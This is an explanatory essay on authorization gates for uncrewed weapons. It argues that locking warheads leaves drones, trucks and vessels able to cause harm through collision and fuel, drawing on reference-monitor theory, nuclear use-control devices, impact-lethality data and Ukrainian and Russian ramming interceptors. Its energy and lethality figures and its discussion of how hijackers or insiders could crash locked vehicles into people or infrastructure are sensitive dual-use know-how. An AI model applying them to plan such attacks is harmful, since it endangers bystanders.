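# What authorization gates must cover when the vehicle itself is a weapon

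## What is an authorization gate, and when is its coverage complete?

An authorization gate is a mechanism on a weapon that keeps a physical function disabled until it has verified a valid order. The function might be releasing a bomb, arming a warhead or firing a gun. Nuclear forces have used coded locks of this kind since the 1960s. Uncrewed vehicles pose a problem that nuclear designers mostly did not face, because the vehicle can do harm without its weapon.

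Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carries two bombs on racks that open only after a sealed computer has checked an order signed by three of five named officials. The engine and control surfaces have no such check and respond to any software that can send commands over the aircraft's internal network. If a program on board commands a release over a town without an order, the racks stay shut. If the program then commands full throttle and a dive at a building, the engine and elevators respond, and the aircraft hits the building with fuel in its tanks and both bombs still locked in place. Nobody has forged a signature or opened the sealed computer. The gate worked throughout, but it didn't check the engine and elevator commands that caused the crash.

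Coverage is the share of the ways a vehicle can do serious harm that pass through the gate. It is complete when no serious way around the gate remains. Residual harm is the harm the vehicle can still do while its warhead stays locked. A gate that covers nine of ten dangerous paths is probably good protection against a random software fault, but a deliberate attacker will look for the tenth. If h(p) is the harm that path p can do, and U is the set of paths that avoid the gate, then the most harm the attacker can do is the largest h(p) in U, and gating a less harmful path does not reduce that maximum.

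### Orders, vehicles and warheads

A signed order is a message with a digital signature, which proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The official signs with a private key. The gate holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them, so someone who captures the vehicle and reads all of the gate's memory won't find a key that can sign orders. If even one digit of a coordinate in the order is changed, the check fails. The order can also carry a scope, which sets limits such as an area, a time window or a permitted act. A signature can't show that the order was wise or lawful.

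Requiring several signers prevents any one of them from acting alone. Computer scientists call this separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) with bank safe-deposit boxes and with nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. Once different people hold the keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Under a three-of-five rule, an attacker needs three keys, and the officials can still act when two of them are unreachable.

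The platform is the vehicle itself, including its airframe, hull or chassis and its propulsion, controls and sensors. The payload is whatever the platform carries, by design or not. On a warhead, a safe-and-arm device prevents detonation until set conditions are met, such as the acceleration of a launch. It protects the people who store and handle the weapon. It doesn't check whether the person launching the munition is authorized, so a thief who launches it in the ordinary way satisfies every condition. An authorization gate adds that check. The safe-and-arm device is an obvious place to fit one, because it already contains a switch that the warhead needs in order to detonate.

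Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones combine platform and payload in one uncrewed vehicle, which has a built-in warhead and destroys itself in the strike. A loitering munition waits near a target area, usually while an operator searches through its camera, and then crashes into a target. A one-way attack drone is an aircraft that typically flies to coordinates entered before launch. Neither has a bomb rack for a gate to lock. A gate can still lock the warhead, but the flight controls can crash the vehicle into the target whether or not the warhead is live.

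Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, made an early proposal for coded keys that switch an autonomous weapon on or hold it back. He wanted the switches to cover both the platform and the individual missiles it carries. However, his keys come from the weapon's own sensor readings of the target. One of his rules leaves the decision to a human operator, but another allows a pre-programmed attack without one. The scheme tests whether a target fits the rules, but it doesn't establish that a person with authority ordered the attack, as a signed order would.

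### Who the gate has to stop

The unauthorized users who matter here differ in the access they have. An insider, such as a maintenance technician or one of the five officials acting alone, has access to the vehicles but not to enough signing keys. An outsider may hijack the control link and send the commands that the legitimate operator would send. The flight software may also deviate from its orders because of a fault, planted code, or a learned controller that behaves in a way nobody intended.

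The US Air Force wanted computers that people with different clearances could share. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, pointed out that existing defences worked as a barrier around the machine and its users, which a malicious user with legitimate access is already past. Defending against such a user therefore requires controls at the point where programs access data and devices. The same reasoning applies to flight software, which is inside the barrier by design. Anderson also assumed that guards and physical security would be provided separately, which is reasonable for a computer centre but less so for a drone in a field.

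None of these users can release the bombs, because they lack the required signatures. But the hijacker already has the flight controls, since the link exists for steering, and the flight software flies the vehicle as its normal function. The insider can probably reach the controls through mission planning or a maintenance port. A gate on the bombs alone therefore leaves the flight controls open to them.

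An insider, a remote hijacker and a faulty program differ in what else they can do. The insider can physically load the aircraft with something no designer planned for, which neither of the others can do alone. A software fault can appear in every aircraft of a fleet on the same day.

### A correct check on an incomplete set of paths

Anderson proposed the reference monitor to counter malicious users. It checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorized references. The list can be written as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted acts in the cells. On the example aircraft, the bomb rack and the throttle would each have a column.

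He required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second requirement corresponds to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For an aircraft, that would include the ground-test mode, the restart after a power failure and the routine that takes over when the radio link drops. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If a gate verified an order at noon and left the racks enabled all afternoon, a weapon could still be released after officials withdrew the order at one o'clock.

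Assume the example aircraft's gate is tamper-proof, as Anderson requires. It also meets his requirement that people can verify it, because a signature check is a fairly short program. Whether it meets his requirement that the gate is always invoked depends on what the gate is meant to protect. If the protected object is the bomb rack, every access passes the check and mediation is complete. If it is the aircraft's power to do serious harm, mediation is incomplete, because commands to the flight controls don't pass through the check. The argument about ramming is about this gap, and stronger cryptography doesn't close it. Longer keys, or five signers instead of three, wouldn't make it any harder to dive the aircraft into the building.

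Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to refuse access by default and list what is allowed, because in any large system somebody will have given some objects too little thought. The gate at the rack follows this advice, since nothing moves without an order. But the aircraft as a whole allows by default, so any function that nobody thought to gate works without authorization.

Anderson drew a conclusion that applies closely to this case. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a fair start on a reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and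 output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off. If the supervisor counted as part of the monitor, it had to be small enough to verify, yet with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into it several times.

On the aircraft, the bomb gate corresponds to the register and the flight software to the supervisor. Software that can steer without a check is part of the security apparatus, whether or not anyone has labelled it that way, and flight software that plans routes and interprets camera images is not a small program. Designers can either bring motion under the check or make whatever commands it as trustworthy as the gate. Either is a large job to start late. Anderson thought there was little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, and that concern applies to a gate added to the bomb rack of an existing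 aircraft.

Recent work on software agents also distinguishes a correct check from a complete one. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify the conditions under which an AI-generated action may receive the authority to execute, and they built a small version for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single permission produced exactly one success, as intended. But they acknowledge that their specification does not establish complete mediation, which requires every path to an effect to pass through the check. They call this a "deployment property", meaning that it depends on how people install the check and what else they leave connected. The test results are weak evidence about weapons because the tests ran entirely in software, with no vehicle. Their acknowledgment about complete mediation is more useful here, since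 they work for a security company that would gain from claiming the opposite.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. A well-made digital signature is about as close to impossible to defeat as engineering gets. A commander who hears that nobody can use the aircraft without three signatures may well post fewer guards at the hangar.

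A gate that covers only the bombs can still be useful. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles serve best as warnings, so a violation calls for a careful review, which may find that the problem is unimportant. If the bombs could flatten a street and the airframe could at worst damage a roof, gating only the bombs removes nearly all of the danger. The case for a warhead-only gate depends on the warhead being able to do much more damage than the vehicle, and for one class of weapon the difference is enormous.

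### Why the lock works on a nuclear warhead

For nuclear weapons, the gate is the permissive action link. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone inserts a prescribed code. The link comes close to complete coverage because a nuclear warhead can cause mass harm in only one very narrow way. In an implosion weapon, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds the fissile material and has to compress it evenly. Bellovin (2004) noted in a lecture on these locks that timing is critical to the yield. A crash, a fire or a stray bullet may set off the explosive somewhere, but it won't reproduce the proper detonation.

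Designers call a nuclear weapon one-point safe if a detonation at any single point in its explosive shell never results in a nuclear yield. The unbalanced forces tear the assembly apart instead, as Crawford (2023) explains in a newsletter on the history of nuclear weapon controls. The Department of Defense requires that, if the explosive goes off at one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. Until the weapon has received its enabling signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must also stay below one in a million for each credible accident, and below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions.

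One-point safety completes coverage by changing the weapon so that a dangerous path no longer leads to the harm, rather than by adding a lock to that path. Removing the accidental paths leaves only the intended firing sequence, which designers can enclose. In modern US warheads, a barrier keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts essential to detonation. Switches called stronglinks control the ways through the barrier, and each responds only to a unique pattern of pulses. One stronglink needs a pattern that a human has to enter and that the weapon does not store. Another needs a pattern that matches the expected trajectory. Detonation also requires components called weaklinks, which fail early in heat or impact, so a fire disables the weapon before it can defeat the barrier.

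Strictly speaking, stronglinks and weaklinks are safety devices against accidents, while the permissive action link, a coded device, guards against deliberate unauthorized use. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes only a modest claim for coded devices in the warhead, that they are meant to "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. Some weapons also have a system that destroys critical components when it detects an attempt to get at them.

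The lock cannot prevent every kind of harm. The chemical explosive can still go off, and intense heat, such as that from burning jet fuel, can turn plutonium into an aerosol and disperse it. The Department of Defense describes a fire-resistant barrier around the plutonium core that should contain the molten metal long enough for people to extinguish the fire, but not every type of warhead has every safety feature. The bomber can also crash into a city with its bombs locked, as easily as the example aircraft can. Coverage looks nearly complete because a nuclear explosion would do far more damage than any of these other harms.

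Nuclear forces also put locks outside the warhead. The 1996 manual distinguishes features of the warhead from those of the wider weapon system, which include a Positive Enable System that requires coded inputs before an intercontinental ballistic missile can be launched. According to the more recent handbook, missile crews on land and in submarines need a code supplied from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one before they can use their bombs or cruise missiles. Not every weapon has every feature, so a launch lock can supplement a warhead lock or replace it.

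A launch lock is a closer model for a drone than a warhead lock is, because it controls the vehicle's trip. A ballistic missile makes only one trip, and the launch lock requires authorization for it. This covers a harm that a warhead lock would not, since a missile in flight with a locked warhead would probably still look like a nuclear attack to the country underneath it. Launch is also a convenient point for a gate because it happens once, at a known moment, and has no innocent use outside tests.

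A conventional vehicle offers no single step like that. High explosive has no counterpart to one-point safety, because detonation from one point is enough to set off a conventional warhead. The warhead's safe-and-arm device does control a narrow step, but it only prevents harm from the warhead. A collision needs only mass, speed and a heading, and the vehicle uses the same throttle and rudder in normal operation. Weapon designers could prevent a lopsided explosion from producing a nuclear yield, but nobody can remove the danger from a moving airframe in a similar way. A gate on the throttle would have to do more than confirm that someone with authority had ordered a flight. It would have to distinguish a flight to the target area from a flight into a building, when both may begin with the same commands.

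## How much harm can a vehicle do with its warhead locked?

A gate on the throttle would be hard to build, and nobody will attempt one unless a vehicle can do enough harm with its warhead locked to justify the work. That harm varies enormously between vehicles. A camera drone that drops on someone might put them in hospital, while a loaded truck at motorway speed can kill several people and keep moving.

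### The energy in a collision

The usual starting point is kinetic energy, E = ½mv², where E is in joules, m is the mass in kilograms and v is the speed in metres per second. The energy doubles when the mass doubles and quadruples when the speed doubles. The table below gives the kinetic energy of six vehicles. It assumes that each one hits a stationary target at the full stated speed, that the mass includes everything on board, and that nothing on board burns or explodes. The last column converts the energy into TNT at the standard rate of 4.184 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. This compares only amounts of energy, since a collision doesn't produce a blast.

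| Vehicle | Assumed mass | Assumed speed | Kinetic energy | TNT holding the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1 kg | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 200 J | 0.05 g |
| Interceptor drone | 3 kg | 87.5 m/s (315 km/h) | 11.5 kJ | 2.7 g |
| One-way attack drone | 200 kg | 50 m/s (180 km/h) | 250 kJ | 60 g |
| Truck | 19 tonnes | 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 5.9 MJ | 1.4 kg |
| Vessel | 500 tonnes | 15 m/s (29 knots) | 56 MJ | 13 kg |
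| Uncrewed jet | 5 tonnes | 250 m/s (900 km/h) | 156 MJ | 37 kg |

The drone speeds are realistic and, if anything, low. An interceptor is a small drone that destroys other drones in the air. Covert Shores' *Guide To Ukrainian Interceptor Drones* lists an advertised top speed of 315 km/h for the Sting, one of the best-known models. For the P1-SUN, it cites Russian estimates of over 400 km/h. The news site DroneXL, relaying a report in The Economist, gives about 350 km/h for the same model. At 350 km/h, a 3 kg interceptor would have 14 kJ of kinetic energy instead of 11.5 kJ. The 3 kg mass is an assumption, and the energy is proportional to it.

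The attack drone in the table resembles the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) gives its mass as 200 kg. Butterworth-Hayes, in a list of interceptors, puts the speed of Shaheds at 200 to 250 km/h. At 250 km/h, the impact energy is 482 kJ, nearly double the figure in the table. Russia has begun flying jet-powered attack drones at 400 to 500 km/h, according to DroneXL. If one of those also weighed 200 kg, it would hit with up to 1.9 MJ.

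The table uses round figures for the truck, vessel and jet that don't represent particular models. Of the three, real ships vary most. A 5,000-tonne ship at the same 15 m/s would have 563 MJ of kinetic energy, ten times as much as the vessel in the table.

### What it takes to injure someone

Aviation regulators set limits on how hard a drone may hit a bystander. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) allows routine flights over people if the injury from an impact would stay below a limit. For one category of drone, the limit is the injury that a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules). For another category, which operators may fly in fewer places, it is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules). The European regulator, EASA, allows 80 joules for a comparable class and asked the FAA to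 move closer to that figure. The FAA refused because the European class must also meet structural and navigation requirements, without which it considered the extra injury unacceptable.

The quadcopter's 200 joules are thirteen times the lower American limit, but the quadcopter wouldn't necessarily break it, because the limit refers to a rigid object and a plastic drone bends, breaks and glances off. Between 2015 and 2019 ASSURE, an FAA-funded research centre, ran more than 512 impact tests and simulations with 16 types of drone and various other objects, using crash-test dummies and later human cadavers. In one impact orientation, a DJI Phantom 3, a common camera quadcopter, needed 130 foot-pounds (176 joules) to cause the same head injury as a rigid object at the FAA's lower limit of 11 foot-pounds. It needed 220 foot-pounds (298 joules) to match a rigid object at the higher limit of 25.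 If the table's quadcopter behaves like the Phantom 3, it falls between the two limits, so a serious injury is plausible and a death fairly unlikely.

That estimate suits accidents better than attacks. ASSURE found that small changes in the drone's orientation or the point of impact caused large changes in the energy transferred. The FAA expects manufacturers to test for the most probable orientations, but an attacker can aim for a more harmful one. Impact energy also doesn't measure cuts, which the rule covers separately by forbidding exposed propellers that would lacerate skin.

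The FAA's rigid-object figures come from the safety rules of military test ranges, where the concern is pieces of missile falling on people. Cole, Young and Jordan-Culler (1997), in *Hazards of Falling Debris to People, Aircraft, and Watercraft*, assembled much of the evidence at Sandia National Laboratories for the team that drafted common criteria for those ranges. They relied mainly on a 1968 study by Feinstein and others, which drew on experiments with live animals, cadavers and gelatin models. From it they built curves that relate impact energy to the probability of death:

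z = (ln E − ln α) / β

Here α is the energy at which half of the people struck would die, β sets how gradually the risk rises with energy, and a table of the normal distribution converts z into a probability of death. In the worked example, α is 55 foot-pounds and β is 0.28. Roughly doubling the impact energy, from 38 foot-pounds (52 joules) to 79 (107 joules), then raises the chance of death from 10% to 90%.

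Other estimates differ a good deal. Cole and colleagues reproduced two sets of figures. In the first, the 50% point is 58 foot-pounds (79 joules) wherever the object strikes. In the second, it is 75 foot-pounds for the head, 173 for the chest, 214 for the abdomen and 457 for the limbs (a range of 102 to 620 joules). They noted that neither set came with an explanation of how it was derived.

This disagreement matters for the quadcopter but hardly at all for anything heavier. The interceptor's 11.5 kJ is eighteen times the highest of these estimates. Even if a flexible airframe reduced the effect twelvefold, as in the Phantom 3 case, the impact would still be equivalent to nearly 1,000 joules from a rigid object. At the table's cautious speed, the attack drone's energy is 400 times the highest estimate. A direct hit by the interceptor or any heavier vehicle would very probably kill a person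 in the open.

### The warhead holds nearly all of an attack drone's energy

A defender of warhead-only gates can accept every figure so far and still argue that the collision is a trivial part of what an attack drone does. Suppose the 200 kg drone carries a 50 kg warhead made entirely of TNT. The warhead then holds 209 MJ, more than 800 times the drone's 250 kJ of kinetic energy, so a lock on the warhead removes over 99.8% of the combined energy. Changing the assumptions makes little difference. For a jet-powered drone at 500 km/h, the lock still removes 99%. If only half of the warhead's mass is explosive and the rest is casing, it removes 99.5% for a drone flying at 250 km/h. An engineer with a limited budget might reasonably fit only that lock.

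For a Shahed-type drone, this is a good argument for having the lock. Blast and fragments reach people outside the drone's path, whereas an inert drone mainly harms whoever or whatever it lands on. Locking the warhead would probably prevent most of the deaths in most impacts. But the objection is based on a 99% reduction in energy, and deaths don't fall by the same proportion.

A few hundred joules are enough to kill a person, so the rest of the attack drone's 250 kJ makes little difference to the person it hits. In the Feinstein data, above a threshold somewhere between 2 and 8 pounds, the chance of death depended on an object's speed but not its mass. Feinstein based the curves for these heavier objects partly on deaths in urban car accidents. By that measure, a 200 kg drone at 50 m/s is about as deadly to the person it strikes as a 19-tonne truck at the same speed, although the truck has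 95 times the energy.

The truck's extra energy matters because it keeps the truck moving. If the truck hits an 80 kg person and carries them along, it loses about 0.4% of its speed, by conservation of momentum. A 3 kg interceptor would lose 96% in the same collision. A truck can therefore injure many people in succession until its driver, an obstacle or automatic braking stops it, whereas an interceptor can injure perhaps one.

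Kinetic energy can overstate the danger of light objects. Cole and colleagues calculated that a baseball pitched at 90 miles per hour carries 87 foot-pounds, or 118 joules. By the harshest set of estimates they reproduced, a hit with that much energy would be fatal nine times in ten. Yet pitches hit professional batters every season, and deaths are extremely rare, though helmets help. Feinstein's group had already found that no single quantity fits every injury. Cuts and penetrating wounds depended on mass times the fourth power of speed, crushing injuries on energy, and injuries from a sudden push on momentum.

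A heavy inert object typically kills a larger share of the people it seriously hurts than an explosion does. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020) gives typical ratios of deaths to casualties, where a casualty is anyone killed or seriously injured. The ratio is 0.6 to 0.8 for large inert debris. For a mixture of explosive and inert debris it is typically 0.25, though it ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. These ratios suggest that the inert drone's share of the deaths is larger than its share of the casualties, and much larger than its share of the energy. An explosion usually hurts far more people, however, so the ratios don't make the inert drone the greater danger.

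### Where the vehicle hits

How much harm a crash does depends mostly on where it happens. Between 2000 and 2003, the Range Commanders Council counted an average of about 17 people a year killed or seriously injured on the ground across all US civil aviation, a small number for a fleet that included airliners far heavier than the jet in the table. That count excludes intentional acts such as the September 2001 attacks, in which hijackers crashed four airliners carrying no warheads and almost 3,000 people died.

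The harm a locked attack drone does depends partly on whether someone can aim it. A software fault that sends the drone off course will most likely put it in a field or on a roof, because people occupy very little of the ground at any moment. A hijacker or an insider can choose where it hits. A fault may still do great harm if it occurs in many vehicles at once. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Ukraine's state defence-technology incubator, told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*, that Russia had launched more than 1,300 Shaheds within 24 hours. If a fleet of that size went astray with every warhead locked, more than a thousand 200 kg objects would fall, each with enough energy to kill anyone directly underneath.

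A collision can also release a hazard already present at the target. For public infrastructure, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) bases its risk limits on the consequences of damage. Where losing a component would only be a nuisance, it allows a one-in-a-thousand chance per mission of damage that takes significant time to repair. Where the damage could have severe consequences for the whole system, the limit is one in a million. The standard covers rockets, artillery and missile tests and leaves uncrewed aircraft to a separate document, but the same reasoning applies to drones. A 250 kJ impact that would break some asphalt in an empty car park might cut off power to a hospital if it hit an electrical substation.

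Other aircraft are particularly vulnerable. Cole and colleagues recommended treating a one-gram fragment as potentially lethal to an aircraft because it might wreck a small turbine engine, although no experiment had confirmed that estimate. A 1 kg quadcopter hovering in an approach path has no kinetic energy relative to the ground, but an aircraft landing at 70 m/s would hit it with 2.5 kJ, twelve times the figure in the table. Locking the quadcopter's warhead, if it had one, would not prevent this collision.

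### Vehicles that carry no warhead

The 99% figure also applies to only one kind of vehicle. If the 5-tonne jet in the table carried the two locked bombs from the earlier example, each with 50 kg of TNT, the bombs would contain 418 MJ and the jet's motion 156 MJ. The lock would block 73% of the combined energy and leave the equivalent of 37 kg of TNT. On a reconnaissance flight without bombs, the lock would block none of the energy.

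The same is true of an uncrewed truck or supply vessel. With no dangerous cargo aboard, all of the truck's 5.9 MJ is in its motion, so a gate that covers only warheads does not restrict it. This reverses the objection's arithmetic, since motion accounts for only about 0.1% of the energy on the slow attack drone. A military could truthfully report that all of its warheads were locked while its heaviest vehicles had no gate.

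Percentages can mislead for the attack drone too, because a deliberate attacker will use whatever capabilities the lock doesn't block. A locked drone may be nearly as good as a live one for killing one particular person, provided it can hit them. But if the attacker wants to destroy an apartment block, the locked 200 kg drone is a very poor substitute, so the warhead gate prevents most of the harm.

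### Fuel

Fuel shows more clearly than the collision figures why energy is a bad measure of harm. Petrol and jet fuel hold roughly 43 MJ per kilogram, about ten times as much as TNT, so 5 kg of petrol contains slightly more energy than the 50 kg warhead. If harm were proportional to energy, as the objection assumes, an attack drone that arrives with 5 kg of petrol and a locked warhead would be about half as dangerous as one with a live warhead, when it is clearly less dangerous than that.

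Fuel releases its energy much more slowly than TNT. TNT needs no air to detonate and releases its energy in well under a thousandth of a second, which creates the blast wave. Fuel burns only where it mixes with air, over seconds or minutes. Fuel sprayed in a crash may ignite as a fireball, but it seldom produces pressures close to those of a high explosive. Including fuel energy in the table would therefore make every crash look like a large bomb blast.

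Fire can do more damage than the collision that starts it. If the 5-tonne jet carried a tonne of fuel, the fuel would hold 43,000 MJ, about 275 times the energy of the impact. In open country, most of the fuel would burn off harmlessly. Inside an occupied building, the fire could spread to furniture and wiring, and the harm would then depend more on the exits and sprinklers than on the aircraft's speed.

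The amount of fuel on board depends on when the vehicle goes astray. A one-way attack drone near the end of its range has almost empty tanks. If somebody diverts it just after launch, the tanks are nearly full, and the nearest people are probably the launch crew or residents near the launch site. Battery-powered quadcopters and interceptors avoid most of the fuel hazard, although damaged lithium batteries can burn fiercely.

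A locked warhead can still add to the harm. The lock prevents the fuze from firing the warhead, but the explosive still arrives with the vehicle, and a severe impact or a long fuel fire may set some of it off. The likelihood depends on the explosive and the casing. Even if the warhead stays intact, someone has to clear 50 kg of explosive from the crash site before the area is safe to use again.

### Drones that destroy by impact

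Ramming is already an ordinary way to use a drone, at least against other drones. Ukraine's P1-SUN takes off vertically, then tips forward to point its bullet-shaped nose at the target. The tip holds a small charge, but pilots say the impact alone is often enough, according to DroneXL's summary of a report in The Economist. This account is second-hand and gives no figure.

The available numbers are for interceptors in general. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones*, reported that total for the first months of 2026, citing an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. Hrytseniuk told Altman in May that interceptors now destroy the majority of Shaheds. The adviser and Hrytseniuk are both Ukrainian officials with a reason to praise the weapon, and neither separated kills by ramming from kills by the charge. The evidence that interceptors work is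 therefore much stronger than the evidence about how often they need the charge.

Descriptions of the weapons don't settle this either. Butterworth-Hayes says the Bagnet interceptor engages its target by direct impact, but Covert Shores lists it with a 1 kg warhead. "Direct impact" may only mean that the drone has to touch its target before the warhead goes off, rather than that it destroys the target by ramming. Defense News says interceptors destroy drones either by ramming them or by exploding a small warhead nearby, and gives a British model that reaches 288 km/h as an example of ramming.

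Russia uses collision too. Rozouvan relays Russian state media reports of a hand-launched aircraft that destroys its targets by blunt impact or with a warhead, in *Russia's Sokol-I interceptor used against Ukraine's Leleka, Blyskavka, Hornet UAVs*. The aircraft flies at 150 km/h, which gives each kilogram about 870 joules of kinetic energy. Its fuselage is polystyrene foam, so the motor and battery presumably do most of the damage. The Russian defence ministry released no information on how effective the impact is.

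Some other Russian drones carry metal rods or trident-like attachments in place of explosives. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said in RUSI's *Russian drone skewers Ukrainian aircraft in mid-air* (2026) that the main advantage would be being able to recover and reuse the interceptor. If that works, a ramming drone isn't limited to the one strike that the table's single impact implies. But Korabelov.info's *Russia is using drones with metal rods* relays a warning that these strikes often damage the attacking drone, and that a direct hit is harder to achieve than a kill with a warhead. Statement's *Russia adopts new tactic against Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Russian crews appear to use the rods mainly against cheap aircraft with foam or polystyrene parts.

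The energy of these collisions depends on the direction of approach. A 3 kg interceptor flying at 350 km/h that catches a 200 km/h Shahed from behind closes at only 150 km/h, and the collision involves about 2.6 kJ. Head-on, the two close at 550 km/h and the collision involves 35 kJ. Even 2.6 kJ can bring down a 200 kg aircraft if it breaks the propeller or a control surface, which the aircraft needs to stay in the air.

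An interceptor with a locked charge could very likely also kill someone on the ground in the open. A pilot or guidance program that can hit a moving aircraft a few metres across with a small airframe can probably hit a person, who is smaller but much slower. Even the gentlest collision, at 2.6 kJ, has four times the energy of the highest of the published estimates for a 50% chance of death, though those estimates assume a rigid object.

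The interceptor record is much weaker evidence of harm to groups of people or to buildings. Aircraft are more fragile than brick walls, and several of the Russian targets are made of foam. People indoors also have protection that a Shahed in flight lacks, and each interceptor destroys only one drone. Even thousands of successful interceptions would not show that a small drone without a live charge can cause mass casualties, and the energy figures suggest that it can't.

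If the pilots of the P1-SUN interceptor are right, the drone could still do much of its normal job with its warhead locked, because users can often do without the charge that designers would naturally put behind the gate.

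## When the drone is the munition, which step counts as weapon release?

On a bomber, the bomb rack is the obvious place for a gate. Opening the rack drops the bomb and, on a typical gravity bomb, also starts the arming, because the falling bomb pulls away from a wire that was holding its fuze safe. On a loitering munition, delivery and arming happen separately. The vehicle is on its way from launch, and its warhead becomes live later, at a point that varies with the design. A designer who wants a gate at "release" has to decide whether to lock the launch or the arming.

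### From launch to impact

A full attack by a loitering munition has seven steps: launch, transit to an area, search, selection of a target, commitment to a final dive, arming and impact. Some weapons skip or reorder these steps. A one-way attack drone with fixed coordinates skips the search because somebody chose the target before takeoff, and some warheads arm soon after launch rather than during the dive. Where the last column of the table is "no", the gate can use an order that the crew loaded before launch.

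| Step | Who or what decides today | What a gate there would stop | What it would leave | Working radio link needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | The crew, on a commander's order | Flights that nobody authorized | Anything the vehicle does once airborne, including a diversion | No |
| Transit | The autopilot on a preset route, sometimes with an operator who can redirect it | Departures from the approved route | A crash along the approved route | No for a fixed route, yes for a new one |
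| Search | Onboard sensors, or an operator watching the camera | A hunt for targets outside the approved area or hours | A crash into something the sensors never looked for | No |
| Target selection | Usually an operator; software on the Harpy and reportedly the V2U | Attacks on targets that software chose alone | A crash with no selected target | Yes to approve a particular target, no for a type of target |
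| Final dive | Usually an operator, then onboard guidance | A guided attack without approval | A dive flown with the ordinary steering controls | Yes for approval at that moment |
| Arming | The safe-and-arm device, once its set conditions hold | The intended explosion | The collision, the fuel and the unexploded warhead | No for an order signed earlier, yes for a fresh one |
| Impact | Nobody | Nothing, because the vehicle has already arrived | The whole collision | No link would help |

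The gates between launch and arming are weaker than they look in the table. Only launch and arming have their own physical functions that a gate can disable: launch needs a catapult, a booster or a motor start, and arming needs a connection to the detonator. Search, selection and the dive are stages of a program that uses the same motor and control surfaces as ordinary flight. Designers could make the program require a signed order before it enters attack mode, but a hijacker who manually steers the vehicle into a crowd never uses that mode. A gate that physically covered the dive would have to sit between the flight computer and the control surfaces and distinguish attack movements from ordinary flight.

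### What manufacturers claim about human approval

Most manufacturers say that a person approves each attack. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined how far public information supports that claim for 24 loitering munitions from ten countries. The sample includes eight from Israel and four from the United States, the established producers, along with designs from newer producers such as Turkey and systems that armies had used in combat. A few never entered service. Bode and Watts left out Iranian designs such as the Shahed-136, partly because they had too little data and partly because the Shahed-136 may not count as a loitering munition.

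A companion work, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), describes what each weapon's software can do in an attack, what role a person plays in targeting, and how much of the flying the vehicle does itself. Its sources are brochures, government press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts. Bode and Watts prioritised material from manufacturers and defence ministries where they could, and native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian systems.

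All 24 weapons in the study appear to have some automated navigation. Manufacturers advertise most of them as having a "human in the loop", meaning an operator must authorize each strike. According to manufacturers or other sources, a majority also have an abort or "wave-off" function that lets the operator call off an attack if, say, a civilian walks into view. The study gives no exact number for either group. At least eight of the weapons appear to have software that recognizes targets or objects.

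Bode and Watts doubt that these claims settle much. Public information has gaps, and manufacturers may exaggerate a product's autonomy to buyers and play it down to the United Nations. A technical description also doesn't show what rules an army gives its operators. In a later article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, they added that much of the available information comes from a narrow set of sources, often linked to the manufacturers. Their decision to prefer official material probably makes this problem worse, although the alternative was often unverified press reports. They also argue for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which gives them a reason to stress these doubts, but the Kargu-2 case below suggests that the doubts are well founded.

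Governments make similar claims. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes algorithms that navigate, identify objects and engage targets, and says a human operator makes the final decision on the target. This is a government's description of its own weapons, though it may well be accurate.

A weapon can require human approval for a strike and still lack an authorization gate. The operator approves a strike by sending a command over the control link. Unless the command carries a signature that the weapon checks, anyone who hijacks the link can approve strikes too. An operator acting alone can also approve a strike that no commander ordered.

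An abort function is weaker still, because the attack goes ahead unless a message arrives, whereas a gate on the warhead keeps it locked until one does. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds before impact, a drone with only an abort function explodes as planned, while a drone whose warhead is still locked hits the target without the intended detonation.

### Where the last human decision falls

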